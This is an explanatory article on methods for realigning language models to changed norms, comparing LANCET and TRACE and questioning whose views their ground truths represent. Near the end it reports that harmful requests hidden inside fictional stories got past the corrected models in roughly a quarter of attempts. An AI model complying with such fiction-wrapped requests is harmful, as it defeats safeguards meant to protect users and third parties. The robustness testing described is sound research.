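# How behavior-correction studies decide what current norms are

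## What does it mean to correct a model to current norms?

Behavior correction, or realignment, means changing an already trained language model so that its answers fit a newer standard of what is acceptable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire most of their knowledge from a huge amount of text. Developers then use human judgments about good and bad answers to shape how the model responds, a stage called alignment. Those judgments become outdated as people change their minds about race, work or what a doctor owes a patient, but the model keeps giving answers based on them.

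Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, write that alignment uses static datasets while preferences change, so some of the training data becomes outdated or wrong. Their example is *Gone with the Wind*, a film that audiences once celebrated and that critics now fault for its portrayal of race. Their method, LANCET, traces bad outputs to the training examples behind them. *The Realignment Problem*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the guidelines that annotators follow when they label training data. These guidelines change with culture, law and industry, so a model trained under the old ones no longer matches the new ones. The paper's method, TRACE, re-sorts the old data under a new policy. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give the example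 of remote work, which many people thought unprofessional before the COVID pandemic and which many industries now accept.

A model can be out of date about quite different things, such as a verdict on a film, a set of annotation guidelines or a workplace convention. The difference matters when a study has to show that its correction worked, because it then needs a ground truth, meaning the answers or labels it treats as correct when it scores the model. Where that ground truth comes from determines what "current" means in the result.

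### How a model learns what is acceptable

Developers align models using preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For example, a user might ask whether working from home will hurt their career. One response warns that managers frown on it, and the other treats it as ordinary. An annotator picks one, and developers collect many thousands of these choices.

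Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the choices into a score. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would pick, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. The usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Stanczak and colleagues write as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

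Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is one point higher, its chance is about 73%. The formula has no term for who the annotators were or when they chose, so the reward model does not record whether another group, or the same group ten years later, would choose differently.

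Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model, by raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating language models, that this simplifies the procedure. The pairs still carry all the information about what counts as better, so swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels would train the model to favor the responses originally rejected.

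Unlearning uses only examples of bad responses. In a common version, developers reverse the usual training step on these responses, which makes the model less likely to produce them. Zhang and colleagues object that this can easily harm the model's general performance, and that the observed bad responses may be too few for the correction to generalize to new prompts. Someone also has to choose which responses to remove, and that choice doesn't determine what the model should answer instead.

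Researchers then have to score the corrected model. Because asking people is slow and expensive, they may instead use a cost model, which is trained on human harm labels to score how harmful a response is, or an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's responses. A cost model approximates the views of the people who labelled its data, at the time they labelled it. A judge's verdicts depend on its training and the instructions in its prompt. Either model's judgments may match the public's, but researchers can establish that only by comparing them.

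### Four things that go by the name of a norm

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms as a group's rules, written or unwritten, about which conduct is fitting, permitted, required or forbidden in a given situation. A norm is thus a shared expectation about what people should do, not one person's opinion. The encyclopedia's entry *Social Norms* (2011) also warns against equating norms with observable behavior or with personal beliefs about right and wrong. It describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform to a social norm because they expect others to conform and because they think others believe they ought to. Since both of these are beliefs about other people, a survey that asks respondents only for their own opinion does not measure them.

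A study of "current norms" could measure what people do, what they approve of, what they think others approve of, or what a written policy requires. These often agree, and then it doesn't matter which one a study measures. But they differ on whether a family in China should tell their mother she has cancer, a question the family might well ask a chatbot.

Many families do not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, cite a meta-analysis in which 50% of relatives chose to conceal the diagnosis. The five studies behind that figure differ so much that its confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%. The paper also cites a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, 72.1% of whom left the decision to the family.

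Approval, by contrast, favors telling the patient. In the Nanjing survey, 70.5% of the 190 staff supported telling the patient directly, so at least 81 of them must have supported it and still left the decision to relatives. Among patients in the meta-analysis, 89.6% wanted to know. But approval also depends on whether respondents answer as caregivers or as patients. For *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, Li, Walker and Nie (2025) interviewed 36 patients, relatives and health workers in Tianjin and Beijing in 2018. Most considered family control of the information better for the patient when they thought as caregivers, but wanted to be told when they imagined themselves as the patient. Thirty-six interviews are too few to estimate a national percentage, but they show how the wording of one survey question could produce a majority for either view.

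Figures on what people believe others want are harder to find for mainland China. One young doctor told Li and colleagues about being afraid of letting the truth slip and then having to face the family. Figures do exist for Taiwan, which has a different health system. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2015) surveyed 314 patients and 177 physicians there in 2010 and 2011. Only one patient (0.3%) would have left a cancer diagnosis to the family, but 13.6% of physicians thought their patients preferred this. For terminal illness, 98.1% of patients wanted to be told, and 85.3% of physicians thought their patients did. These physicians were guessing at patients' wishes, not at a rule that patients endorse, and most guessed right. But the wrong guesses leaned toward not telling patients, and a physician who acts on one continues the old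 practice.

In the extreme case, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance, members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Polling does not reliably solve this problem, because people who believe they are alone in their view may hide it from an interviewer too. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that a machine built on stated preferences can therefore end up following norms that many in the community would like to drop.

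Written law is another source of norms. According to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Article 1219 of China's Civil Code requires medical staff to explain the patient's condition to the patient, or to close relatives when telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate. The word "inappropriate" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation. The Code is also ambiguous about the limits on relatives overriding a competent patient, according to *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*. Taiwan's law is firmer. Since January 2019, it has required institutions and physicians to tell patients their condition and prognosis, according to *Forgoing life-sustaining treatment*.

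A researcher could defend any of three answers from the chatbot as the one that reflects current norms. "Tell her, gently and soon" matches what most patients want and probably fits the statute. "Let the family decide, and wait until after the operation" fits common practice. "Your relatives will expect you to keep quiet" might correctly report expectations in that family, even if the relatives are wrong about one another.

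This also happens outside China. Naghavi, Salimi and colleagues (2023) found in *Communication with cancer patients* that 83% of 153 caregivers in Iran thought it better for the patient to know. But of the 127 who said whether anyone had talked with their own relative about the cancer, 63.8% said nobody had.

Norms also change over time. In a 1961 study that Li and colleagues cite, 90% of American physicians did not routinely tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. Court cases in the early 1970s set off a debate about patients' rights, and informed consent has since become standard practice. A model that gave an American family the advice of 1961 would be out of date, and almost anyone would agree that correcting it was reasonable. But the same correction applied in Tianjin would give the model a standard that is current somewhere else. For "public opinion" to be testable, it has to mean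 the distribution of views in a defined population at a stated time.

### Three possible targets

Bringing a model up to date with current norms may mean matching it to public opinion in that sense, to a written policy, or to the researchers' own judgment. A written policy is a set of explicit rules, chosen by a developer or researcher, that determine which responses comply. The researchers' own judgment enters whenever a team chooses the bad examples or labels the test questions itself. Stanczak and colleagues list the current sources of alignment rules as domain and legal experts, documents such as the UN's declaration of human rights, public input and, in some cases, "designer instincts". Any of these can yield a sensible rule, but only public input involves asking members of the public, and even then the answer covers only the people who took part.

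Papers switch between the targets without marking the change. The abstract of *The Realignment Problem* describes annotation under "policy specifications that change over time", which refers to written policy. Its lay summary describes how a model can drift away from "what we actually want now". Neither the abstract nor the summary identifies the population that "we" refers to. Zhang and colleagues likewise group "contemporary human preferences and societal norms" together, although the cancer example shows how far preferences and norms can diverge.

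A model's score on a test built for one target is weak evidence of how well it meets the others. Suppose a company writes the rule "always advise telling the patient", corrects its model, and finds that 95 of 100 test answers comply. The 95 measures obedience to the rule. The same training might well have produced 95 for the rule "always defer to the family", yet the two rules cannot both describe what a given population thinks. Conversely, if a population splits 60 to 40 on the question, a model that reproduces the split exactly will get full marks on a test against opinion but break the company's rule in a large share of its answers. When researchers supply their own labels, a high score shows that the method moved the model to where the team wanted it, but it takes separate data to find out whether anyone outside the team agrees.

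All three are legitimate targets. A hospital's chatbot should presumably follow the law even where public opinion differs, and majorities have supported very harmful norms, especially discriminatory ones. A developer may also have excellent reasons for not matching the public. The problem arises when a paper aims at one target and reports success at another.

The form of this that matters most here is substitution, in which researchers instill their own views in a model while describing them as current norms. Its honest counterpart is tracking, which moves the model's answers to match the public's current views. Researchers can substitute their views without acting in bad faith. If their views seem obvious to them, they can choose the bad examples, instruct the judge and read the score without noticing that much of the public disagrees. On most questions, substitution and tracking are indistinguishable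 because the researchers and the public give the same answer. They differ only on contested items, the test questions where those answers differ, so whether an evaluation could detect substitution depends on how it handles these items.

In a position paper, Stanczak and colleagues observe that researchers have worked extensively on updating a model's factual knowledge, but that using the same techniques to change values and norms "remains underexplored". Chen and colleagues, who reviewed work from 2020 to early 2026, call continual alignment, the repeated updating of what a model treats as desirable, "the most under-studied" of the three training stages they cover. Most of the methods they found guard against forgetting, where a model loses good behavior it once had, and few deal with conflict between two norms that are both in force. They also found no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment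 that contains such conflicts, and the existing test suites are small and not yet widely used. Without a common test, each study has to supply its own ground truth.

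## How does influence-based correction decide what is outdated?

LANCET, the method of Zhang and colleagues, relies on someone to supply answers that the model should no longer give, rather than identifying what is outdated itself. It then finds the training examples most responsible for those answers and retrains the model against them. In the experiments, the researchers used a cost model to pick harmful answers as the unwanted ones. Their ground truth was therefore a standard of harm and contained no information about how norms had changed.

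### Tracing an answer to its training data

In the opening figure of Zhang and colleagues' paper, a hypothetical user asks a model how to review *Gone with the Wind*. The model praises the film, including its loyal Black servant and kindly slave owners. The training data in the figure include a 2006 review that gives the film 10/10, a 2024 review that gives it 1/10 for romanticizing a brutal era, and an irrelevant sentence about the wind going calm. The task is to find which of these produced the answer.

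The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and see how likely the same answer is. Suppose the original model gives the admiring answer 20% of the time. If that falls to 15% without the 2006 review, the review made the answer more likely. If it rises to 24% without the 2024 review, that review made the answer less likely. Deleting the sentence about the wind should change nothing. This method requires one retraining per training example, which takes too much compute for a large language model.

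Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The estimate relies on gradients. The gradient of an answer gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that answer more likely. In simple form, the influence of training example $m$ on unwanted answer $q$ is

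$$I(m,q) \approx g_q^\top C^{-1} g_m$$

where $g_q$ and $g_m$ are the two gradients and $C$ is a matrix describing how sharply the model's predictions respond to changes in each direction. Imagine a model with only two parameters, and ignore $C$. If the admiring answer has the gradient (2, 1) and the 2006 review has (1, 1), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A gradient of (−1, 0) for the 2024 review gives −2, and (1, −2) for the sentence about the wind gives 0. A positive score means that training on the example made the unwanted answer more likely, and a negative score means that it made the answer less likely.

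For a real model, $C$ is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Zhang and colleagues introduce LinFAC, which treats a block of several layers as one layer. By their formulas, this takes roughly 40 times less computation for a typical block than EK-FAC, the approximation they compare it with. They also first select 100 candidate examples with TF-IDF, a keyword-matching method, and score only those.

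The score measures an example's effect on one answer, not whether the example is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues found that some harmful training examples received negative scores, which marked them as corrections. This happens because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. If a user asks how to make money illegally, an example that promotes drug trafficking can lower the probability of an answer about bank robbery. The researchers solved this by grouping similar unwanted answers and scoring each example against the whole group. A similar problem could arise with the film. A review that praised only the costumes might lower the probability of the answer about loyal servants, and so count as a correction.

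### Retraining on ranked pairs

LANCET next forms pairs, each with one strongly positive and one strongly negative example. The influence scores replace the human choices that DPO uses, and the two examples may answer different prompts. The core of the training objective is

$$L = \log \sigma\left(I^{+}\Delta^{+} + I^{-}\Delta^{-}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two influence scores, $I^{+}$ and $I^{-}$, are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the example's new probability to its old one, so it starts at zero. Training minimizes $L$. For example, if the scores are 0.9 and −0.6, and the model becomes half as likely to produce the first example and twice as likely to produce the second, the sum in brackets goes from 0 to about −1.04, and $L$ falls from −0.69 to −1.34. Two further terms discourage the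 model from changing its predictions on examples with little influence and from moving far from its original parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the sign of this objective, and the unwanted answers became more likely, which is a good check that the scores capture a real effect. LANCET could therefore presumably restore the 2006 view of the film as readily as remove it, depending on who lists the unwanted answers. TRACE, the method in *The Realignment Problem*, sets the direction explicitly through a written policy that determines which preference pairs to reverse.

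### Who decided what was undesirable

To test LANCET on outdated norms, researchers would need a training set with outdated examples and a record of the bad answers those examples caused. Zhang and colleagues write that "no existing data is available to simulate this scenario". Their experiments use unsafe or harmful examples instead, and do not include *Gone with the Wind*.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, and the Safe RLHF dataset, whose responses carry human safety labels. The researchers first used these labels to decide which responses counted as harmful. They mixed 39,819 responses labelled safe with 1,890 labelled unsafe, which made up about 4.5% of the total. They trained one model on the mixture, which they call the impure model, and another with the harmful data removed.

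To find bad answers caused by the unsafe data, the researchers then had the contaminated model answer each prompt three times, scored the answers with openly released cost models, and kept the cases where harmfulness had risen most. This gave the 92 undesirable outputs that LANCET had to correct. They used another 91 prompts, which were not part of the correction, to test whether the improvement carried over.

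The same annotation project produced the safety labels that defined the contamination and the data that trained the cost model for detecting its effects. According to *Safe RLHF* (2023), the paper behind the dataset, the cost model learned from these safe or unsafe labels and from human comparisons of which response was less harmful. Zhang and colleagues used reward and cost models again to choose which saved version of LANCET to keep, and once more to score the result. If the annotators had a mistaken or dated idea of harm, the error would affect every stage and the final score would not reveal it.

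The researchers made the final judgments themselves, rating the answers to the 92 prompts from 1 to 7 for overall quality, with a focus on factors such as coherence, informativeness and relevance. None of those three factors concerns norms, so a well-written, detailed and relevant answer in the spirit of the 2006 review could earn a 7. The researchers rated independently of one another, but the paper describes no step to hide which model wrote each answer.

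### What the scores show

The harm and helpfulness scores below come from the cost and reward models, range from 0 to 1, and are averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Authors' rating, 92 prompts | Harm, same 92 prompts | Harm, 91 unseen prompts | Helpfulness, unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model | 3.12 | 0.784 | 0.723 | 0.474 |
| Retrained without unsafe data | 4.70 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.449 |
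| Fine-tuned on corrected answers | 4.12 | 0.657 | 0.727 | 0.478 |
| DPO on corrected answers | 4.64 | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.481 |
| Gradient ascent (simple unlearning) | 1.41 | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.035 |
| LANCET | 5.82 | 0.616 | 0.587 | 0.510 |

LANCET reduced the cost model's harmfulness score on unseen prompts from 0.723 to 0.587, and helpfulness went up slightly. It is less clear whether LANCET beats retraining, because its lead over the retrained model is 0.043, about the size of the spread that the researchers report for each model (0.035 and 0.042).

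In the version published at the AI conference AAAI, Zhang and colleagues omit this experiment and report results for two older models on two other datasets, BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH. Retraining produced a slightly less harmful model than LANCET in three of the four comparisons. Together, the experiments suggest that LANCET reduces harmful output about as much as retraining without the harmful data, but does not require that retraining.

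On the 92 prompts, the cost model scored LANCET and the retrained model almost equally, at 0.616 and 0.608, but the authors rated LANCET much higher, at 5.82 against 4.70. They also preferred LANCET in all four comparisons in the published version. Some of this preference may reflect better answers, since the reward model scored LANCET's responses on those prompts as more helpful, at 0.479 against 0.402, and the authors were rating qualities close to helpfulness. But they may also have recognized and favored the output of their own method. Blind ratings by outsiders would have settled the matter.

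Beating the paper's human-correction baselines is also weak evidence that LANCET can replace human correctors. These baselines are two models trained on corrected answers, but the paper describes the corrections as "based on" GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and does not explain what people contributed.

The published version has a better comparison because Anthropic-HH already contains responses that annotators preferred. With those responses as the corrections, DPO reached harm scores of 0.521 and 0.532 on the two models, and LANCET reached 0.476 and 0.493. But the annotators made their choices in 2022 or earlier, when the dataset was built, so their preferences didn't necessarily reflect current public views either.

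Gradient ascent, the common form of unlearning, got by far the lowest harm scores because it damaged the model so badly that it produced chaotic text. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) defends nonsense as a tolerable outcome when developers have few resources and mainly want to stop harmful output. But nonsense would be no use when a norm has changed. Someone who asks how to review *Gone with the Wind* needs an answer, which will probably take some view of the film, and a low harm score does not show that the model has learned the right view.

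### Can unsafe data stand in for outdated data?

The substitution is reasonable because neither the influence score nor the training objective depends on why an answer is unwanted. Advice on fraud and an old film review both enter the calculation as gradients. Yao and colleagues reason similarly about unlearning. They list harmful answers, copyrighted text and breaches of a changed policy as separate uses, but treat all three as the same technical problem of quickly removing the effect of certain training examples.

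With unsafe data, researchers also know which examples caused the behavior. Zhang and colleagues had added the unsafe examples themselves, so they could check whether the examples with high influence scores were the unsafe ones, and could compare LANCET with a model trained without them. Researchers have no such record of which examples teach a model outdated attitudes. Many outdated norms, especially racist ones, are also harmful. If LANCET failed on planted harmful examples, there would be little reason to try it on anything subtler.

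This defense works only if outdated examples behave like planted ones, but outdated examples may be much harder to find. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones and tested whether influence functions could find the harmful ones. On Llama 2 7B, the best of three influence methods was 95% accurate when half the data were harmful, 52.5% when a quarter were, and 7.3% when 8% were. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two examples, stayed above 97%.

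Li and colleagues did not test LinFAC or EK-FAC, so their result does not refute LANCET. In one BeaverTails experiment, unlearning examples selected using EK-FAC scores left a harm score of 0.158, compared with 0.201 for examples selected by keyword matching. Zhang and colleagues also found that LinFAC identified unsafe examples about as accurately as EK-FAC or better. So influence scores probably do help when 4.5% of the data are planted harmful examples. But an old attitude to race is spread across novels, reviews and news stories, and a model may have absorbed most of it during its original training on huge amounts of text. LANCET searched only the much smaller dataset that the researchers added afterwards.

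Repetition makes the search harder still, because deleting any one of a thousand texts that express the same attitude may change almost nothing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, warns that influence functions may miss cases where only removing a whole group has a measurable effect. Influence scores can also overstate a group's effect. A group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores, but Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. When they used standard influence scores to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen data did worse than randomly selected data.

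Old and new views of the same subject are also hard to tell apart because they use much the same words. A 2006 review and a 2024 review of *Gone with the Wind* will both mention slavery, servants and the plantation, and may differ only in their verdict. Keyword matching cannot separate them, and influence scores may also separate them poorly. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), standard scores rely too much on the syntax of the prompt and cannot direct the search to the trait of interest.

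*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models with and without sentences that had a chosen property. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many lacked the property. In a search for the Wikipedia sentences that had taught a model a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both the city and the country, and another 66% mentioned just one of them. These percentages may not carry over to Llama 3.1, which is far larger than the models tested, or to attitudes, which differ from facts. The same failure is still likely with film reviews, because a search for an attitude could easily return texts that only share its subject.

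For some grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues needed to compare scores for a correct and an incorrect sentence that differed only in the target property. The equivalent for the film would be an outdated and a current answer that differed only in their view. Whoever wrote the current answer would have to decide which view is current, which is the question the correction was supposed to address.

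Better influence functions might overcome these technical problems, but the unsafe data would still contain no norms that changed over time. Advice on robbing a bank, for example, was unacceptable in both 2006 and 2024. An outdated norm is one that a population used to accept and that some of its members may still accept. Zhang and colleagues used no example whose correct label had changed, so their results would look the same if no norm had ever changed. Annotators, researchers and most of the public also agree about bank robbery, so the harmful data contain few of the contested items that would reveal substitution.

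*Gone with the Wind* is more contested than the data that replaced it. The figure contrasts a 2006 review with one from 2024, but people praised and criticized the film in both years, and the paper cites no survey of how many did either. Before LANCET could correct a model's answer about the film, someone would have to list the admiring review as an undesirable output.

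## What is tested when researchers write the new policy themselves?

LANCET needs someone to list the answers a model should stop giving. TRACE, the method in *The Realignment Problem*, needs someone to write a new policy, which it uses to re-sort the developer's old preference pairs. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in a revised version at ICML in 2026. In its experiments, the researchers wrote the new policies themselves and measured how well the corrected models followed them.

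### Sorting old preferences under a new policy

TRACE starts with a model that developers have already aligned and the preference pairs they used to align it. On the method's project page, *TRACE*, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) object to paying people to relabel all the pairs under a new policy, saying that revised guidelines can be ambiguous and that annotators drift in how they interpret them. In the code that Sen Sharma and colleagues released, GPT-4o instead reads the new policy and marks each response in a pair as compliant or non-compliant.

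Take the earlier pair of responses about working from home, one a warning that managers frown on it and the other treating it as ordinary, and suppose that the annotators preferred the warning. What TRACE does with this pair depends on the new rule:

| New rule | Warning | "It's ordinary" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat remote work as normal | Violates | Complies | Invert: prefer the old loser |
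| Give no career advice | Violates | Violates | Punish: make both less likely |
| Mention possible costs to a career | Complies | Violates | Retain: keep the old behavior |

The punish branch exists because the old loser isn't necessarily right when the old winner is wrong. The preprint calls the opposite assumption the "False Dichotomy Problem".

TRACE also retains a pair when both responses comply. According to the conference slides for *The Realignment Problem*, such a pair contains no new preference signal. That is true if a rule only permits or forbids responses, but norms often change by degrees. If people have gone from tolerating remote work to favoring it, and the new rule permits both responses, TRACE will keep the model's old behavior.

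### From sorted pairs to a new model

Training compares the model being corrected with a frozen copy of the original. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$, define

$$\Delta(y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is a response's probability under the new model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the frozen copy. The value starts at zero and rises as the new model shifts toward $y_1$ and away from $y_2$. If $y_w$ is the old winner and $y_l$ the old loser, the loss for an inverted pair is

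$$L_{\text{invert}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_l,y_w)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss with the labels swapped, although the project page calls it IPO, the name of a different method. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to $\Delta$, and the researchers' example command uses 0.3. In the remote-work example, suppose training doubles the probability of the "ordinary" response and halves that of the warning. Then $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51.

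For a punished pair, the loss falls when either response becomes less likely:

$$L_{\text{punish}}=-\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Halving both probabilities lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.19. As with other forms of unlearning, this loss does not specify what the model should answer instead. The researchers therefore offer an option in which GPT-4o writes a new response and the model learns to prefer it to the previously preferred one. They warn that using a language model this way may cause "value leakage", presumably meaning that GPT-4o's own values enter the corrections. The preprint's experiments nonetheless use such corrections without human validation, while the released code lists them as a variant.

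For retained pairs, TRACE penalizes the new model when its predictions on the old winner differ from the frozen copy's. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

TRACE doesn't treat all conflicts equally. It gives each inverted or punished pair $i$ an impact weight, computed in two steps:

$$a_i=\max\big(0,\;g_J^\top g_i\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}$$

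Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the pair's own loss and $g_J$ is the gradient of the loss on a small reference batch that represents the new policy. The product $g_J^\top g_i$ resembles LANCET's influence score without the matrix $C$. For example, in a model with two parameters, let the batch have the gradient (1, 2). Pairs with gradients (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1) get products of 3, 1 and −2. TRACE sets the negative one to zero and rescales the others, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The full objective is then

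$$L=\sum_i w_i L_i+\alpha\sum_j \text{KL}_j$$

where $i$ runs over the inverted and punished pairs, $j$ over the retained ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

TRACE builds its reference batch, which the researchers call "gold", from pairs that GPT-4o has just sorted, with no human labeling. Up to a third are retained pairs in their old order, and up to a third are inverted pairs in their new order. Each remaining pair compares the previously preferred response from a punished pair with a compliant response drawn at random from the whole dataset. Which direction counts as progress therefore depends on how GPT-4o interprets the policy.

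Removing any part of the method reduced either compliance or general knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the complete version produced compliant responses 70.7% of the time, compared with 58.1% without the sorting and 62.8% without the impact weights. Dropping the KL penalty raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.2 to 64.1.

### Where the new policies came from

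The experiments used two datasets and three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. One dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, is a public collection of preference pairs organized around 19 categories of harm. The researchers built the other, SynthValueBench, so that they would know how a policy change affected every pair.

SynthValueBench begins with an old policy of four rules. The new policy keeps two of them, which forbid help with financial crime and intellectual property infringement. It reverses the rule on personal attacks. The model previously had to avoid insulting or demeaning anyone, but now, when a user asks for a critique, it must act as a "critical evaluator" and give sharp, even confrontational feedback that isn't hateful. The health rule becomes stricter. The model already had to refuse specific medical advice, and now it must also refuse to discuss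 or describe alternative medicines and homeopathic remedies.

The researchers took 30,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, 20,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response that followed the old policy and one that broke it. The researchers then used the new policy to label each pair as retain, invert or punish. They reviewed 500 random pairs by hand, fewer than 2% of the total, to confirm that the pairs were faithful to the policy.

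The new policy labels its rules "Retained", "Inverted" and "Punished", so the researchers evidently chose the changes to use every branch of TRACE. That is sensible for testing a mechanism, but the changes are not examples of norms known to have shifted. The paper does not identify a population that has come to want harsher criticism from chatbots, and a ban on even describing homeopathy would probably divide the public, since many people use it.

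For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers wrote a much longer policy that sorts the 19 harms into four priority tiers. Violence and human trafficking are in the top tier, animal cruelty in the second, discrimination in the third, and financial crime in the lowest. The policy allows exceptions, such as educational content about digital crime or therapeutic content about mental health. It also requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty, consider diverse global perspectives, offer constructive alternatives where possible, and point to sources. Many people would rank these harms differently; a victim of fraud, for example, might place financial crime higher.

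Some of the preprint's sample answers show how a policy about form can affect an answer's substance. When asked "Should we ban abortions?", the model under the old policy replied that views vary and offered neutral information about laws and ethics. After TRACE, it gave a longer answer that described arguments on both sides. It cited the World Health Organization on the risks of unsafe abortion and the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, on the harms of strict bans, but it cited nobody for the opposing view. The new policy requires sources and diverse perspectives, but not sources for each side, so GPT-4o could reasonably mark this answer compliant even though an opponent of abortion might find the old one fairer.

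On civil disobedience, the old model refused to condone any lawbreaking. The corrected model credited protesters such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. with significant social progress, while warning about legal consequences and public order. Many people would prefer the new answer, but the preprint's evaluation did not measure people's preferences.

### How often the corrected models comply

The main automatic measure is target policy agreement, the percentage of a model's responses that comply with the new policy. GPT-4o scores the responses. Because it also sorted the training pairs, an unusual interpretation of a rule could affect the training and then count as correct in the test.

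The researchers compared TRACE with two alternatives. DPO-Gold is a model fully retrained with DPO on data relabelled under the new policy. U2A (Unlearning to Align) comes from *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* by Feng, Li and colleagues (2026). It estimates how much removing each bad example would improve a model's alignment, then concentrates the unlearning on the examples whose removal would help most.

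| Measure | U2A | TRACE | DPO-Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy agreement, preprint (SynthValueBench) | 54.7% | 70.2% | 100% |
| Policy agreement, conference version | 55.8% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Annotators preferred it to U2A, PKU-SafeRLHF | – | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Annotators preferred it to U2A, SynthValueBench | – | 85.3% | 92.4% |

The preprint's 100% for full retraining was probably set by definition rather than measured, because the table labels that row as the policy's own oracle. The conference version's 73.8% comes from a test in which the researchers started with GPT-4o's labels and later added errors. Against that figure, TRACE is only 3.6 points behind full retraining, instead of almost 30. Even a model retrained on all the relabelled data broke the policy about a quarter of the time in that test.

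DPO-Gold is also a weaker standard than its name suggests. The project page describes it as "gold-standard full re-annotation", but in the released code GPT-4o supplies the new labels. The code also keeps the old order for punished pairs, so plain DPO on them would teach the model to prefer one non-compliant response to another, which might explain part of the shortfall. Another baseline, Naive Oracle DPO, reached only 52.2% on Llama and 53.9% on Gemma with 20,000 pairs, compared with 70.7% and 71.8% for TRACE. The repository does not explain why DPO-Gold did so much better than Naive Oracle DPO, since both used GPT-4o's labels.

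U2A was at a disadvantage because it learns only from bad examples, and unlearning polite feedback does not teach a model to give sharp, useful criticism. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that learning "what to generate" is as critical as knowing what to unlearn. When they also gave U2A good examples, its performance improved, and with as many good examples as DPO received, it outperformed DPO. TRACE's lead over U2A therefore shows that preference pairs help with a policy change, but the two methods did not have the same information.

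A developer would care most about the absolute agreement rate of 70.2%, which means that about three in ten responses still violate the new policy. Compliance also weakened when the researchers hid harmful requests inside fictional stories. These attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE, 24.6% against U2A and 11.3% against DPO-Gold. These results contradict a caption in the preprint that calls TRACE's resilience "nearly indistinguishable" from that of full retraining.

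### What the annotators agreed about

Human annotators also judged the models. They saw a prompt and three responses, one each from DPO-Gold, TRACE and U2A, and chose the response that best followed the new policy. They did not know which model had written each response, a safeguard that the LANCET paper does not describe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% of cases. The preprint also reports that they preferred DPO-Gold to TRACE in 68.2%.

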